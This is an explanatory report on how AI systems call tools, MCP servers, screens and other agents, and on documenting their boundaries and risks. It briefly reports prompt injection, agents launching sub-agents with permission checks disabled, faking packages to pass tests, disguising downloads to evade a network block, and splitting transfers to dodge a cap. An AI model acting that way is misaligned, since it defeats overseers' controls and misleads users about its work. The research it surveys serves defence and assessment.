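# How AI systems connect to external tools, equipment and other AI agents, and how to document the interfaces and their risks

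## How an AI system acts through tools, equipment and other agents

An AI model is a trained network that turns input into output. By itself it produces only text or other data, so it can write an order for surgical gloves but cannot place it. Developers therefore surround the model with ordinary software that reads its output and acts on it. The model and this software together form an AI system. The central part of the software is the host, the program that runs the model, shows it the available tools, carries out its tool calls and asks the user for approval. A tool is a function outside the model that the model can call through the host, such as a database search or a payment.

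The large developers divide the work in much the same way. In *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the application developer defines the available operations and their inputs, the model chooses when to request one, and code outside the model runs it. OpenAI's *Function calling* likewise leaves execution to the application. An ordinary program therefore holds each request before it takes effect and could refuse it. How much that program can learn from the request depends heavily on the form of the connection.

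A hypothetical clinic uses an AI system as its purchasing assistant. Staff type requests in plain language, and the assistant has six external connections.

| Connection | What it does | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| read_inbox | Returns messages from the purchasing mailbox | Outsiders' text enters the model's input |
| read_patient_calendar | Returns appointments, to help estimate demand | Patient data enters the model's input |
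| send_email | Sends a message from the clinic's address | Information leaves the clinic |
| place_order | Orders goods from a supplier | The clinic owes money |
| set_fridge_temperature | Changes the target temperature of the vaccine refrigerator | A wrong value can spoil the vaccines |
| Supplier's sales agent | Another company's AI agent, which discusses prices and stock | That agent acts on systems the clinic cannot inspect |

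Programmers use the term side effect for any change or data flow that a tool causes beyond returning its answer. Sending an email and committing the clinic's money are both side effects.

### One order from start to finish

Suppose a nurse types that the clinic is short of medium gloves and needs 20 boxes. The supplier offers place_order through a separate program, which the host reaches by the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools that other programs offer. The host first requests the list of tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that each entry has a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which formally defines the arguments the tool accepts. The host adds these entries to the model's input, along with the nurse's message. The entries take up space there and cost money. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20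 functions at the start of a turn, mostly because models choose more accurately from a short list.

The model might then reply in prose, request read_inbox to look up the product code on the last invoice, or request place_order immediately. It has no access to a tool's code, only to the tool's entry in the list and, after a call, the result.

If the model selects place_order, its output contains a structured block with the tool's name and the arguments, here a product code and the number 20. The model stops generating after this block, and the order has not yet been placed.

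The host can now confirm that place_order is on the list, that the arguments fit the schema and that 20 boxes is under any limit the clinic has set. It can also show the call to the nurse and wait for approval. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call and that the host display a tool's inputs before sending them, but it does not require any particular form of user interaction. A host that sends every small order without asking can still comply with MCP, so one has to check the host and its settings to learn whether an approval step exists.

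Once the nurse approves, the host sends the request to the supplier's program, which has to validate the inputs itself and then enters the order in the supplier's system. Entering the order is the side effect, and it happens on a computer that the clinic does not run.

The supplier's program returns a result, such as an order number and a delivery date. If the product no longer exists, it returns an error, which the host should pass to the model so that the next attempt can use different arguments. The host adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. The model may then request another tool, which repeats the cycle, or write a closing message to the nurse. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide to letting Claude control a screen, warns that the model sometimes continues as if an action had succeeded without checking. The order number in the supplier's result is therefore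 better evidence that an order was placed than the model's closing message.

A model receives both results and instructions as input through the same channel, which makes it vulnerable to prompt injection. Prompt injection is text in material the model reads that it wrongly treats as an instruction. A supplier's email could contain such text, and the assistant might then request an order or a message that nobody at the clinic wanted.

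### What the host can check before the effect

The simplest form of the loop is function calling, where the developer writes the tool's code inside the application. The host receives the tool's name and every argument before anything runs, and the developer can read the code that will run. OpenAI advises developers not to let the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. If the clinic's software supplies the delivery address, the model cannot get it wrong, and there is one less argument to check.

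Some tools run on the model provider's computers instead of the developer's. For web search, web fetching and code execution, Anthropic usually completes the operation before the developer's application receives the response, which reports what ran. In those cases, only the provider can check an operation before it runs, though the developer can decide beforehand whether to enable the tool.

With an MCP tool, the host still receives the full request in advance, but the program that handles it belongs to someone else. The clinic's host can inspect the product code and the quantity, but not what the supplier's program does with them.

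When a model acts by writing a short program for the host to run, approval covers the whole program instead of a single action. In its guide to computer use, OpenAI points out that one such call can combine several actions with loops and conditions, and it recommends this method for its GPT-6 Astra model over individual mouse and keyboard actions. The host has the whole script before running it, but the script may not show how many actions it will take. For example, if a script orders gloves "until stock reaches the target", the number of orders depends on figures it reads as it runs. Much of the checking therefore moves to the sandbox, the isolated environment where the script runs, because limits on network access and permitted operations apply there whatever the script contains.

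The host has the least information about what a request will do when the model is operating a screen. Anthropic's toolset for operating a screen has 17 actions, including taking a screenshot, clicking and typing. A request may be just a left click at position 512, 742, and whether that click opens a menu or submits an order depends on what the screen shows at that moment. The model can also return several actions at once, and Anthropic tells developers who want human confirmation to seek it before each action, because one batch can complete a multistep task. The page can still change after a click is approved, so a sample program by OpenAI checks the position of the permitted button again just before clicking.

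A browser connection that reads the page's structure can improve on raw coordinates by identifying a button by its label. Another of OpenAI's samples finds the button labelled "Create badge" this way, and permits only that button and one particular name in the form. Permission can also be much broader. According to Anthropic's *Computer use safety*, Claude asks the user before it accesses each application on a computer. That prompt covers the whole program, and an email program can both read and send messages.

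Laboratory and factory machines usually have a controller with its own programming interface. In August 2026 Anthropic opened a preview of a common layer over these interfaces, which it describes in *Model Hardware Standard research preview*. Fortune's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists* (2026) reported that the aim is to connect any model to the equipment, not just Anthropic's own. Each device gets a driver, which is software that translates simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature" into commands the machine accepts. The driver also produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an operator can adjust and which safety limits apply. The host can check a call like set_fridge_temperature fairly easily, because it has one number to compare with a known range. Checking is harder when the model chains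 commands into a code file that the devices carry out without the model's involvement at each step, because the host then has to read a script.

The last form is a connection to another AI agent. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for these connections. The request is typically a message in ordinary language. The clinic's host can read the assistant's message to the sales agent and hold it back if it mentions a patient, but the host cannot see which tools the sales agent can call or what instructions the supplier gave that agent.

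### The Model Context Protocol

Developers gave models tools well before there was a common standard. OpenAI's WebGPT, from December 2021, issued search and browsing commands in a text-only web browser. Meta's Toolformer, from February 2023, learned to insert calls to a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools into its own text. OpenAI added function calling to its programming interface in June 2023. Each link between an application and a data source still needed its own code. In November 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented MCP, created by David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, as the replacement for that custom code. Competitors soon took it up. Wikipedia's *Model Context Protocol* lists TechCrunch reports of OpenAI's adoption in March 2025 and, in April, of Google's plans to follow.

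A year after the launch, Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* counted thousands of servers, the programs that offer tools. By July 2026, the main software kits for building MCP connections had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), the maintainers' release announcement. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure at over 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year, and reported more than 950 servers in Claude's directory. Download counts overstate use because automated systems fetch the same kit again each time they rebuild a program, but the growth is hard to dispute.

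MCP has three roles: host, client and server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host coordinates the system, keeps the full conversation, enforces security policy and handles the user's consent. Clients run inside the host, and each connects to exactly one server. Servers offer the tools and may run on the same machine or remotely. By design, a server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. In the clinic, the supplier's server therefore has no direct access to the patient calendar. However, the model has read the calendar, and details from it can still reach the server if the model includes them in the arguments of a call.

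Messages follow JSON-RPC, a convention for calling a function on another computer by sending structured text. Under the specification of 28 July 2026, the request for the nurse's gloves could look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "place_order",
    "arguments": {
      "product": "GLOVE-M",
      "boxes": 20
    },
    "_meta": {
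      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "clinic-assistant",
        "version": "1.0"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The tool's name and arguments come from the model's output, and the host's software adds the rest of the request. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires two fields under `_meta`, the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and a server must reject a request that lacks either. The sample request in the release announcement omits both, so programmers should not copy it unchanged. The client's name and version are optional, and the protocol does not verify them, so a server should not trust a request just because it bears the name "clinic-assistant". Separate authorization rules cover permission.

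When the request travels over the web, its headers repeat the method and the tool's name, so a gateway at the edge of the clinic's network could block every place_order call without reading the message body.

Including all this description in each request is new. In the previous version, a client began with an introductory exchange, received a session number and attached it to everything it sent afterwards, as Model Context Protocol (2026) explained when it published the release candidate in May. The server stored the rest, which tied the client to one copy of the server. The July specification removed the session. Each request now carries the information needed to process it, so any copy of the server can answer it.

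Some tasks do need memory across calls, and some need a question answered partway through. If the nurse must confirm a price, the supplier's server returns a result marked "input_required", and the client sends the original call again with the answer attached. For longer tasks, the server can issue a handle. For example, one tool creates a shopping basket and returns its number, which the model includes in each later call. The number is visible in the arguments, but the list of goods stays on the server. A nurse asked to approve the purchase of basket bsk_a1b2c3 therefore cannot tell from the request what it contains, unless the host has kept track of what was added.

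## Where the AI system ends

The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for some AI systems, and *Annex IV* lists what goes into it. One item covers the outside hardware and software that the system works with, as well as any that it "can be used to interact with". To describe this, a provider has to know where the system ends, but the annex contains no test for that.

Where the system ends affects how much the provider has to document. If a payment service is outside the system, a general description of the interaction is enough. If it is inside, the provider must also include it in the description of the architecture and in the account of third-party tools that the provider "used, integrated or modified". Providers therefore have some incentive to define the system narrowly.

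The wording covers two kinds of connection. An office assistant that ships with a calendar connector and support for MCP "interacts with" the calendar and "can be used to interact with" any MCP server a customer might install later, including ones not yet written. Read literally, the second phrase has almost no limit, because an assistant that can run commands can be used to interact with nearly any program. The annex does not spell it out, but a workable reading is that the provider describes the kinds of connection that are possible: which protocols the system supports, who can add a tool, and what the host allows a new tool to read or change. Many products need such a reading. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and found that 20 supported MCP.

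### Control, function and responsibility

There are at least three ways to draw the boundary of an AI system. A boundary based on control includes the parts that a particular party can change, replace or switch off. One based on function includes the parts that the task needs. One based on responsibility includes the parts that a particular party is responsible for by law, under a contract or because of a public promise.

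Control, function and responsibility often give different boundaries for the same system. For example, an agent might book flights through an airline's website that the agent's developer cannot change. The website is outside the system if the boundary is based on control, but inside it if the boundary is based on function, because the agent cannot book a flight without it. A boundary based on responsibility splits a single purchase between companies, because the airline is responsible for a wrong fare on the page but probably not for an agent that buys a ticket to the wrong city.

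Control of commercial AI products is already split among several parties. According to Staufer and colleagues, OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software in ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot, which makes business software, runs its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models and lets customers configure them. Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as a "joint product" of the platform and the business user, neither of which fully controls or sees what the other contributed. All the companies had limited control over external tools. If each party documents only what it controls, some parts of the working system will go undocumented.

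The right criterion for deciding where an AI system ends depends on the purpose. Control is useful for finding who can repair a fault, and responsibility for finding who has to answer for it. A safety assessment should start from function, because the harm a system can do depends on everything that takes part in the task, whoever owns it.

### Five hard cases

The table applies the criteria from the provider's side. The last column is a plausible allocation and not a legal finding.

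| Part | Can the provider change it? | Does the task need it? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in command shell | The shell tool, but not the programs on the user's machine | Usually, for programming | The provider for the tool, the deployer for the machine |
| MCP server that the user installed | No | Only if the agent uses it | The server's operator and the user; the provider's share is open to dispute |
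| Sub-agent from the same provider | Yes | Often not | The provider |
| Tool that the agent wrote for itself | Not in advance | Yes, for that task | No obvious party |
| Open web browser | The browser, but not the pages | Yes, for web tasks | Site owners for the pages; the agent's conduct is in dispute |

A command shell takes up one line in a list of tools, but it gives access to every program on the machine. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a six-step job in a private GitHub repository. Some agents had an MCP server with 44 tools, and others had only a shell and GitHub's command-line program. Two of the seven hosts in the study had no MCP support, and they completed every run. To stop the MCP agents from using GitHub's command-line program, the researchers had to point the agents' shell at a directory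 that held no credentials. The boundary of a shell therefore depends on the credentials and network access available to it, which the tool list doesn't show.

In the same experiment, agents frequently ignored the interface that the researchers had assigned to them. This complicates the case of the MCP server, because a server can be installed and still have no function in a particular task.

A sub-agent is another instance of a model that the main agent starts to do part of the job. It is part of the system by the criteria of control and responsibility. The criterion of function is less clear, since the main agent could often do the work alone, sometimes better. *LOCA-bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower inside Anthropic's own agent framework than when run directly, probably because the framework encouraged it to launch many parallel sub-agents. In contrast, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*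 (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, found that teams of agents reached the 95% mark on a programming benchmark with an eight-hour limit in 30.0% of attempts, compared with 20.4% for single agents. However, DeepSeek had trained the model for teamwork.

A sub-agent can have different permissions from the agent that launched it, even when both come from the same provider. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports very rare cases in which the model launched sub-agents with permission checks disabled. A sub-agent's settings therefore need to be checked separately, even if it runs on the same model.

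Tools that an agent writes for itself do not exist when anyone approves the system. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired a widely used benchmark of programming tasks and cut the agents off from the internet. Some agents that could not download a software package made a fake one, and some served the fake from a local stand-in for the download site. The fakes passed the tests in the agent's own workspace but failed in a fresh one, to which the researchers had copied only the submitted changes. By function, such a tool is part of the system for as long as it exists. The deployer can at least decide whether to keep it for the next task.

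Companies are already arguing about responsibility when agents can browse the open web. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching content for a user works "just like a human assistant". No provider could list every page such an agent might reach, so a useful description would have to state the browser's limits, such as which sites it can open and whether it can log in.

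### Why a test of the model alone does not carry over

Developers often assess a model by giving it questions and grading its answers. If tools change what the system can do and what input the model receives, and assessors test only some sets of tools, then developers need a further reason to apply a good result for the model alone to a working system with tools.

The best evidence of how tools affect a model's ability comes from experiments that test the same model with and without them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that its model scored 36.8% without tools and 63.9% with them. Claude Opus 5 went from 56.3% to 63.6%. With tools, the gap between the two models shrank from 19.5 points to 0.3.

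Changing the interface matters less if the model can reach the same things through it. DeepSeek ran one version of its model in eight set-ups of the host, which researchers also call a harness or scaffold. The model solved 65.5% to 74.2% of the tasks in one programming benchmark and 84.1% to 90.6% in another. Dan and colleagues found even smaller differences for two of the three open-weight models they tested. One of their hosts offered only a command shell, and the other two added separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. Scores on the best and worst hosts differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The choice of host explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an agent solved a task, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task.

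These results weaken the premise in its broad form. But every host in that comparison could run commands, so none gave the model access that the others lacked. The premise is much stronger for tools that give a model access to something new.

Some comparisons show far larger gaps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects figures in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one host and 34% in another, while GPT-5 Medium scored 46% and 12%. The hosts differed in many ways, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap came from the tools. Extra tools can also reduce performance. In one case from the software company Vercel, the success rate rose from 80% to 100% when the number of tools fell from 15 to two.

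Interest in this question goes back to SWE-agent, a 2024 host for programming tasks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a model from that period, scored 23.2% in SWE-agent and 38.8% in a rival host. Scores for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Stronger models may depend less on a well-designed interface, though the narrower range combines scores from two versions of the model.

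A safety assessment also has to cover refusals, which can change greatly when a model has tools. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, put the same harmful requests to eight open-weight models and added the tools in stages. An agent-style system prompt alone changed refusal rates little. Refusals fell once the models could see the tools, even though they were told to answer in words. When told to use the tools, the models refused 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points less often than in chat. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of the requests in chat, 55.1% with the tools visible and 9.6% when told to use them. The scoring differed slightly between conditions, since another model judged the chat replies while the researchers searched the tool output for harmful calls.

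In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested only harmful requests that a model had refused in chat. Across five open-weight models, 10% to 52% of these requests led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. The tool prompts named particular tools, which may have made a call more likely, but Rodríguez and colleagues left out requests that hinted at a tool and still found a drop. In the Gupta study, safety reminders in the system prompt lowered the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

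*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes a small experiment that illustrates how access to a tool can change a model's behavior. A simulated bank capped transfers at $1,000 and banned splitting a payment to get around the cap. Llama 3.1 70B never recommended a violation in chat. With a transfer tool, it made or attempted a forbidden transfer in up to 85% of cases, depending on how the researchers framed the request. In one example, it declined to move $2,000 in chat but sent $1,000 twice when it had the tool.

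These are all open-weight models, and several are small or old. The size of the effect in the strongest closed models is less clear. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests as a coding agent and 85.7% when operating a computer, but the two tests used different requests, so comparing these numbers does not isolate the effect of the tools.

Tools change what reaches the model, almost by definition, and Dan and colleagues measured how much this can matter. While preparing their benchmark, they noticed that a frontier model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks, so about a third of the successes had depended on a website that few people would count as part of the system.

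Hostile material can also reach an AI system through its interfaces. In a prompt injection benchmark that Anthropic reports for Fable 5.1, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time when the model operated a screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other tools. The scenarios differed and an older model answered about half of the coding runs, so these rates are not a clean comparison of interfaces. The older model was about equally robust, though, so its use probably does not explain the gap.

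The premise about assessors is well supported, at least for what companies publish. Staufer and colleagues found safety documentation specific to the agent, as opposed to its underlying model, for only four of the 30 products, and no information on testing by outsiders for 23. There can be good reasons to avoid testing inside products. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, runs every model in one common host because the tools in commercial products change between releases, and scores from them would partly reflect the product's engineering. This allows a fair comparison between models but doesn't test the products themselves.

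Even a test that gives a model tools can understate what it could do with better ones. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's account of a biology exercise in which teams ran into significant operational problems. Anthropic attributed these problems to particular product surfaces and tool use, not necessarily to the model's ability.

Test results for a model alone are a poor guide to the whole system once tools let the model reach new material or take real actions. Results for a model with tools transfer better to a system with new tools, provided that the new tools only give the model access that the assessors have already tested in another form.

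### The objection that nobody can test every tool

Ten tools that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations. With a shell or a browser, the number of combinations has no practical limit. If an assessment applied only to the exact set of tools tested, assessors would never finish.

But assessors can group tools by the access they open, such as reading private files, sending messages or running code, and test typical examples from each group. Dan and colleagues found small differences between hosts, which supports this approach, at least for programming ability. Inkling's 7.5 points are a reason to leave a margin. A tool that opens a new kind of access would need a new test, while another file editor probably would not.

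Assessors can also test a limit that applies regardless of which tool the agent uses. Dan and colleagues blocked all network traffic during the task except to the model itself, rather than trying to list every website an agent might misuse. In one run, Gemini disguised a download request as traffic to the permitted address, but the block still stopped it. Assessors who have confirmed that such a limit works do not need to test every tool subject to it.

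Both methods rely on knowing what the agent did during the test. Since the agents in the GitHub experiment often ignored their assigned interface, assessors should work from a log of calls and commands rather than the list of available tools.

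## What a tool says it does and what it does

A model chooses a tool from its entry in the host's list, not from its code, so the entry's accuracy matters a great deal. Software can check a request against the entry's input schema, but MCP has no comparable check for the plain-language description, so the model has to rely on the description unverified.

### What software can check

A tool that searches for files by name might have a schema that requires one argument, which has to be text. If the model leaves the argument out or sends a list of numbers, the server can reject the call, whatever the tool is for. The Model Context Protocol also lets a tool have an output schema, which defines the form of its results. The server must then return results in that form, and the client should check them.

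A result can match its schema and still be wrong. If the schema requires a list of file names, an empty list is valid whether the tool searched the whole disk or nothing. The schema also doesn't cover anything else the tool did during the call, such as sending the search term to another company.

The checkable parts of tool definitions seem to be in good order. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 JavaScript servers at random from MCP's official registry and tried once to start each one. Only 195 worked, but none of their 2,766 tools had a serious fault in its schema, and only seven lacked a description. Afsar did not test whether the descriptions were true.

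Most tools come with little documentation beyond the minimum. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports that all 1,856 MCP tools it examined had a name, a description and an input schema, but only 234 had an output schema. Only 7% of the descriptions contained any security guidance.

### Seven kinds of inconsistency

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, define the mismatch between a tool's description and its code formally. They treat a tool as a pair, T = (D, C). D is everything the model can read about the tool, namely its name, input schema and description, and C is the code. Φ stands for the tool's function and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings. The definition of description-code inconsistency (DCI) is then:

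`DCI(T) := (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)`

The symbol ∨ means "or", and ⊈ means "is not contained in". A tool is inconsistent if its claimed function differs from its actual function, or if it has any side effect not declared in D.

The formula requires a tool's function to match its description D exactly, so a tool that does less than described is inconsistent. Side effects only have to be among those D declares, so a tool whose description warns that it may write a log file still passes if it never writes one. This is reasonable because a needless warning usually does less harm than a missing one. However, a developer could meet the side-effect requirement by listing every imaginable effect, which would make the list useless.

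Shi and colleagues illustrate their seven subtypes with variations on a file search. The first four concern the function and the last three concern side effects.

| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | "Search local files by name" | Searches local files and cloud storage |
| Overclaimed functionality | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches local files only |
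| Misclaimed functionality | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the local file |
| Ambiguous functionality | "Process local files" | Searches local files by name |
| Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name" | Builds an index of the full disk, then searches |
| State mutation | "Search local files by name" | Opens the folder to every user of the computer, then searches |
| Data leakage | "Search local files by name" | Searches, and uploads the search term to an outside server |

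The boundaries between the subtypes are not sharp. A tool that searches cloud storage also sends the search term off the computer, so the first row could also count as data leakage. If a tool's description covers local and cloud files but its code searches local files and email, the tool is inconsistent. However, it fits none of the four functional subtypes as the formulas define them, because its claimed and actual functions overlap only in part. Resource use counts only above a threshold, and the study's prompts refer to "excessive" consumption without giving a figure. The total number of inconsistent tools is therefore more reliable than the breakdown by subtype.

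### One tool in ten

Shi and colleagues applied the definition to Python servers from several online marketplaces. They extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and found that 1,907 of the tools (9.93%) were inconsistent. These tools came from 775 servers, or 35% of the total.

Another 2,170 of the 19,200 tools (11.3%) had no description for the researchers to compare with the code. Of the 17,030 tools with a usable description, 11.2% had descriptions that were inconsistent with their code.

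The descriptions are probably missing because the software kit for Python can take a tool's description from the docstring, an explanatory note that programmers write at the top of a function. If there is no docstring, the tool is released without a description, and the developer may not notice. Afsar found almost no tools without descriptions among working JavaScript servers, so 11.3% is a poor estimate for MCP as a whole.

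Overclaiming was the most common fault, at 35.4% of the inconsistent tools. The four functional subtypes together made up 75.2%, and undeclared side effects made up the other 24.8%. Shi and colleagues suggest that many developers describe what they intend to build. Others may forget to update a description when the code changes.

#### How the checker works

The researchers had 19,200 tools to check, too many to read by hand, so they built DCIChecker, a program that examines code without running it. It finds the function behind each tool and follows its calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep. This limit misses little, because only 4.7% of the calls at the third level led to more of the project's own code. DCIChecker also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests, file deletions and reads of the settings where programs often keep passwords.

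A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the description with the collected code. Its answers depend heavily on the prompt. When prompted to look for consistency, it caught only 47% of the inconsistent tools in a hand-labelled sample. When prompted to look for inconsistency, it caught all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged were consistent. DCIChecker uses both prompts and accepts the result if they produce the same subtype or both find no fault. Otherwise, it gives the model both lines of reasoning and a third prompt that requests a decision. The third prompt was needed in 38% of the hand-labelled cases.

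With all three prompts, 96.00% of the tools DCIChecker flagged were inconsistent (its precision), and it flagged 97.46% of all inconsistent tools (its recall).

The recall figure is too high for the collection as a whole. The hand-labelled sample had 200 tools that the checker had flagged and 200 that it had passed. Human reviewers found that the checker was wrong about 8 of the flagged tools and 5 of the passed ones. But in the full collection it passed 15,123 tools, nearly eight times as many as it flagged. If 2.5% of those are inconsistent, as in the sample, it missed about 378 tools and correctly caught about 1,831. That gives a recall of about 83% and raises the estimated rate of inconsistency from 9.93% to about 11.5% of all tools. The recall estimate is based on only five missed tools in the sample, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 94%.

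Conventional security scanners are a poor substitute for DCIChecker because they look for dangerous code, not false descriptions. The researchers made 280 inconsistent examples by altering consistent ones. The code scanners Semgrep and Bandit flagged 12 and 58 of them, while DCIChecker caught 263. It did worst on ambiguous descriptions, catching 26 of 40, which is understandable because people could also disagree about when a description is too vague.

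#### What the faults can lead to

Shi and colleagues inspected cases by hand and identified five kinds of consequence. The mildest is that the task fails. For example, one tool was described as providing local weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates.

Some tools take actions that the user would not expect. According to its description, one tool for a trading exchange required the user to approve each order, but its code submitted orders directly. This is partly an overclaim, and overclaiming can be dangerous when the missing function is a safeguard. A model that relied on the description might send an order as though the user could still stop it.

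Other tools use the computer's resources in ways their descriptions don't mention. One returned the text of a document, as described, but also saved an intermediate file on every call. Such files can gradually fill a disk.

Some tools also breached privacy. A PDF converter that supposedly ran locally uploaded each file to an outside service. A tool meant only to repeat a message added a secret key to its reply.

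Someone could also deliberately use a harmless description to hide harmful code. This differs from tool poisoning, in which the description itself contains instructions aimed at the model. Mismatches between description and code can occur without an attacker, and most of the examples could be honest mistakes.

The researchers did not run the tools against live systems, so the cases show what the code would do. The study does not report how often anyone was harmed.

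### The chance of meeting a faulty tool

A typical agent has more than one tool. If each tool had a 9.93% chance of being inconsistent, independently of the others, the chance that ten tools included at least one faulty one would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0993)^10 ≈ 0.65

About 65% of sets of ten tools would contain at least one faulty tool if the tools were picked individually from the whole collection. But people install servers, each of which comes with all its tools, and faults are not spread evenly over servers.

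Shi and colleagues found that 183 servers (8.27%) each had three or more inconsistent tools, and that these servers accounted for 60.3% of all cases. Tools on the same server often share an author, a template and a documentation style, so a mistake in one is likely to recur in others. On servers with several inconsistent tools, 66% of those tools had the server's most common subtype of inconsistency.

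When faults cluster, fewer servers are affected. The average server had 8.7 tools. If faults were independent, about 60% of servers that size would have at least one faulty tool, but only 35% of servers did. Clustering does not explain the whole gap, because servers vary in size. Small servers have fewer chances of a fault, so the share would be at most 60% even if faults were independent.

Someone who connects two servers at random, with about 17 tools between them, would have up to an 84% chance of getting at least one faulty tool if faults were independent across tools. The observed rate of faults per server puts the chance at about 58% (1 − 0.65²). This still assumes a random choice, and people may well prefer popular servers, which could be better or worse than the rest.

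Tools that don't match their descriptions cluster on the same servers, with about 2.5 on each affected server. Fewer servers are therefore affected than if these tools were spread evenly, but each affected server has more of them. Finding one false description is a reason to check the server's other tools before using them.

### How wording affects the choice of tool

A description can also be poor without being false. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, February 2026) sorts the faults of MCP descriptions into 18 kinds under four headings: accuracy, functionality, completeness and conciseness. Functionality means that the text makes clear what the tool is for and when to use it. The 10,831 servers in the study date from March 2025, four months after MCP's launch, so the counts may no longer hold.

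The most common fault was a repeated tool name, such as `read_file`, with 7,894 cases. Repeated names are less serious than they sound, because MCP recommends distinct names only within a server, and hosts can add a prefix for each server to tell the tools apart. The 3,449 cases of a wrongly explained parameter are more worrying, because a model could make a well-formed request that contains the wrong kind of value. Another 3,093 cases had no description of what the tool returns.

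Wang and colleagues then tested whether a tool description's wording affects which tool a model chooses. They wrote better and worse descriptions for ten types of server, kept the code the same and replaced the tool names with random identifiers. Over 1,000 queries, the model chose a tool 17.8% of the time when its description explained its functionality well and 6.2% when it did so poorly, a difference of 11.6 percentage points. Accuracy made a difference of 8.8 points, completeness 5.9 and conciseness 1.5.

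The model had no access to the code, so it could not check whether a description was accurate. It presumably chose accurate descriptions more often because they fitted the query better. A false description that fitted equally well might have been chosen just as often.

In a second experiment, closer to a real marketplace, Wang and colleagues assembled ten groups of five existing servers that did the same job and rewrote the description of one server in each group. The model chose the rewritten server 72% of the time, ranging from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems. They compared this with the 20% expected by chance, not with the same server's share before the rewrite, so part of the advantage may predate the new description.

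Both experiments used only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Newer models may understand poor descriptions better, which would shrink the effect, but they still can't see the tool's code. As long as wording influences which tool a model chooses, a developer who exaggerates can get calls that would otherwise go to a more honest competitor, and the protocol doesn't penalise this.

### MCP's four behavioural annotations

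One response to unreliable prose is to add labels that software can read. In March 2025, MCP introduced such labels, called tool annotations, which the tool's author supplies. Besides a display title, there are four annotations, each a yes-or-no value describing the tool's behaviour. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, explains what a host can do with them.

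| Annotation | Question | Value if absent | What a host can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its surroundings unchanged? | No | If yes, skip the request for confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something, as opposed to only adding? | Yes | If yes, warn the user before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | If yes, try again after a failure |
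| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside systems or people? | Yes | If yes, examine the result for untrusted content |

The defaults are deliberately cautious. A host that follows them assumes that an unlabelled tool can change and destroy things, is unsafe to repeat and contacts the outside world. An honest developer would label a local file search as read-only and closed to the outside world, and a host that trusts the developer could then run it without asking. The version that uploads the search term would need to be labelled as open to the outside world, although "outside" can mean beyond the computer or beyond the company's network, depending on where the server runs.

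The annotations also lack details that a host may need when a call fails. Suppose a host calls a tool to pay an invoice and the connection fails before a reply arrives. The payment may or may not have gone through, so trying again could pay the invoice twice, and giving up could leave it unpaid. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) points out that `idempotentHint` is a claim that a call is safe to repeat, but it provides no idempotency key, the unique number by which a server can recognise a repeated request. There is also no annotation for whether the host can look up the result of a call or undo it with another.

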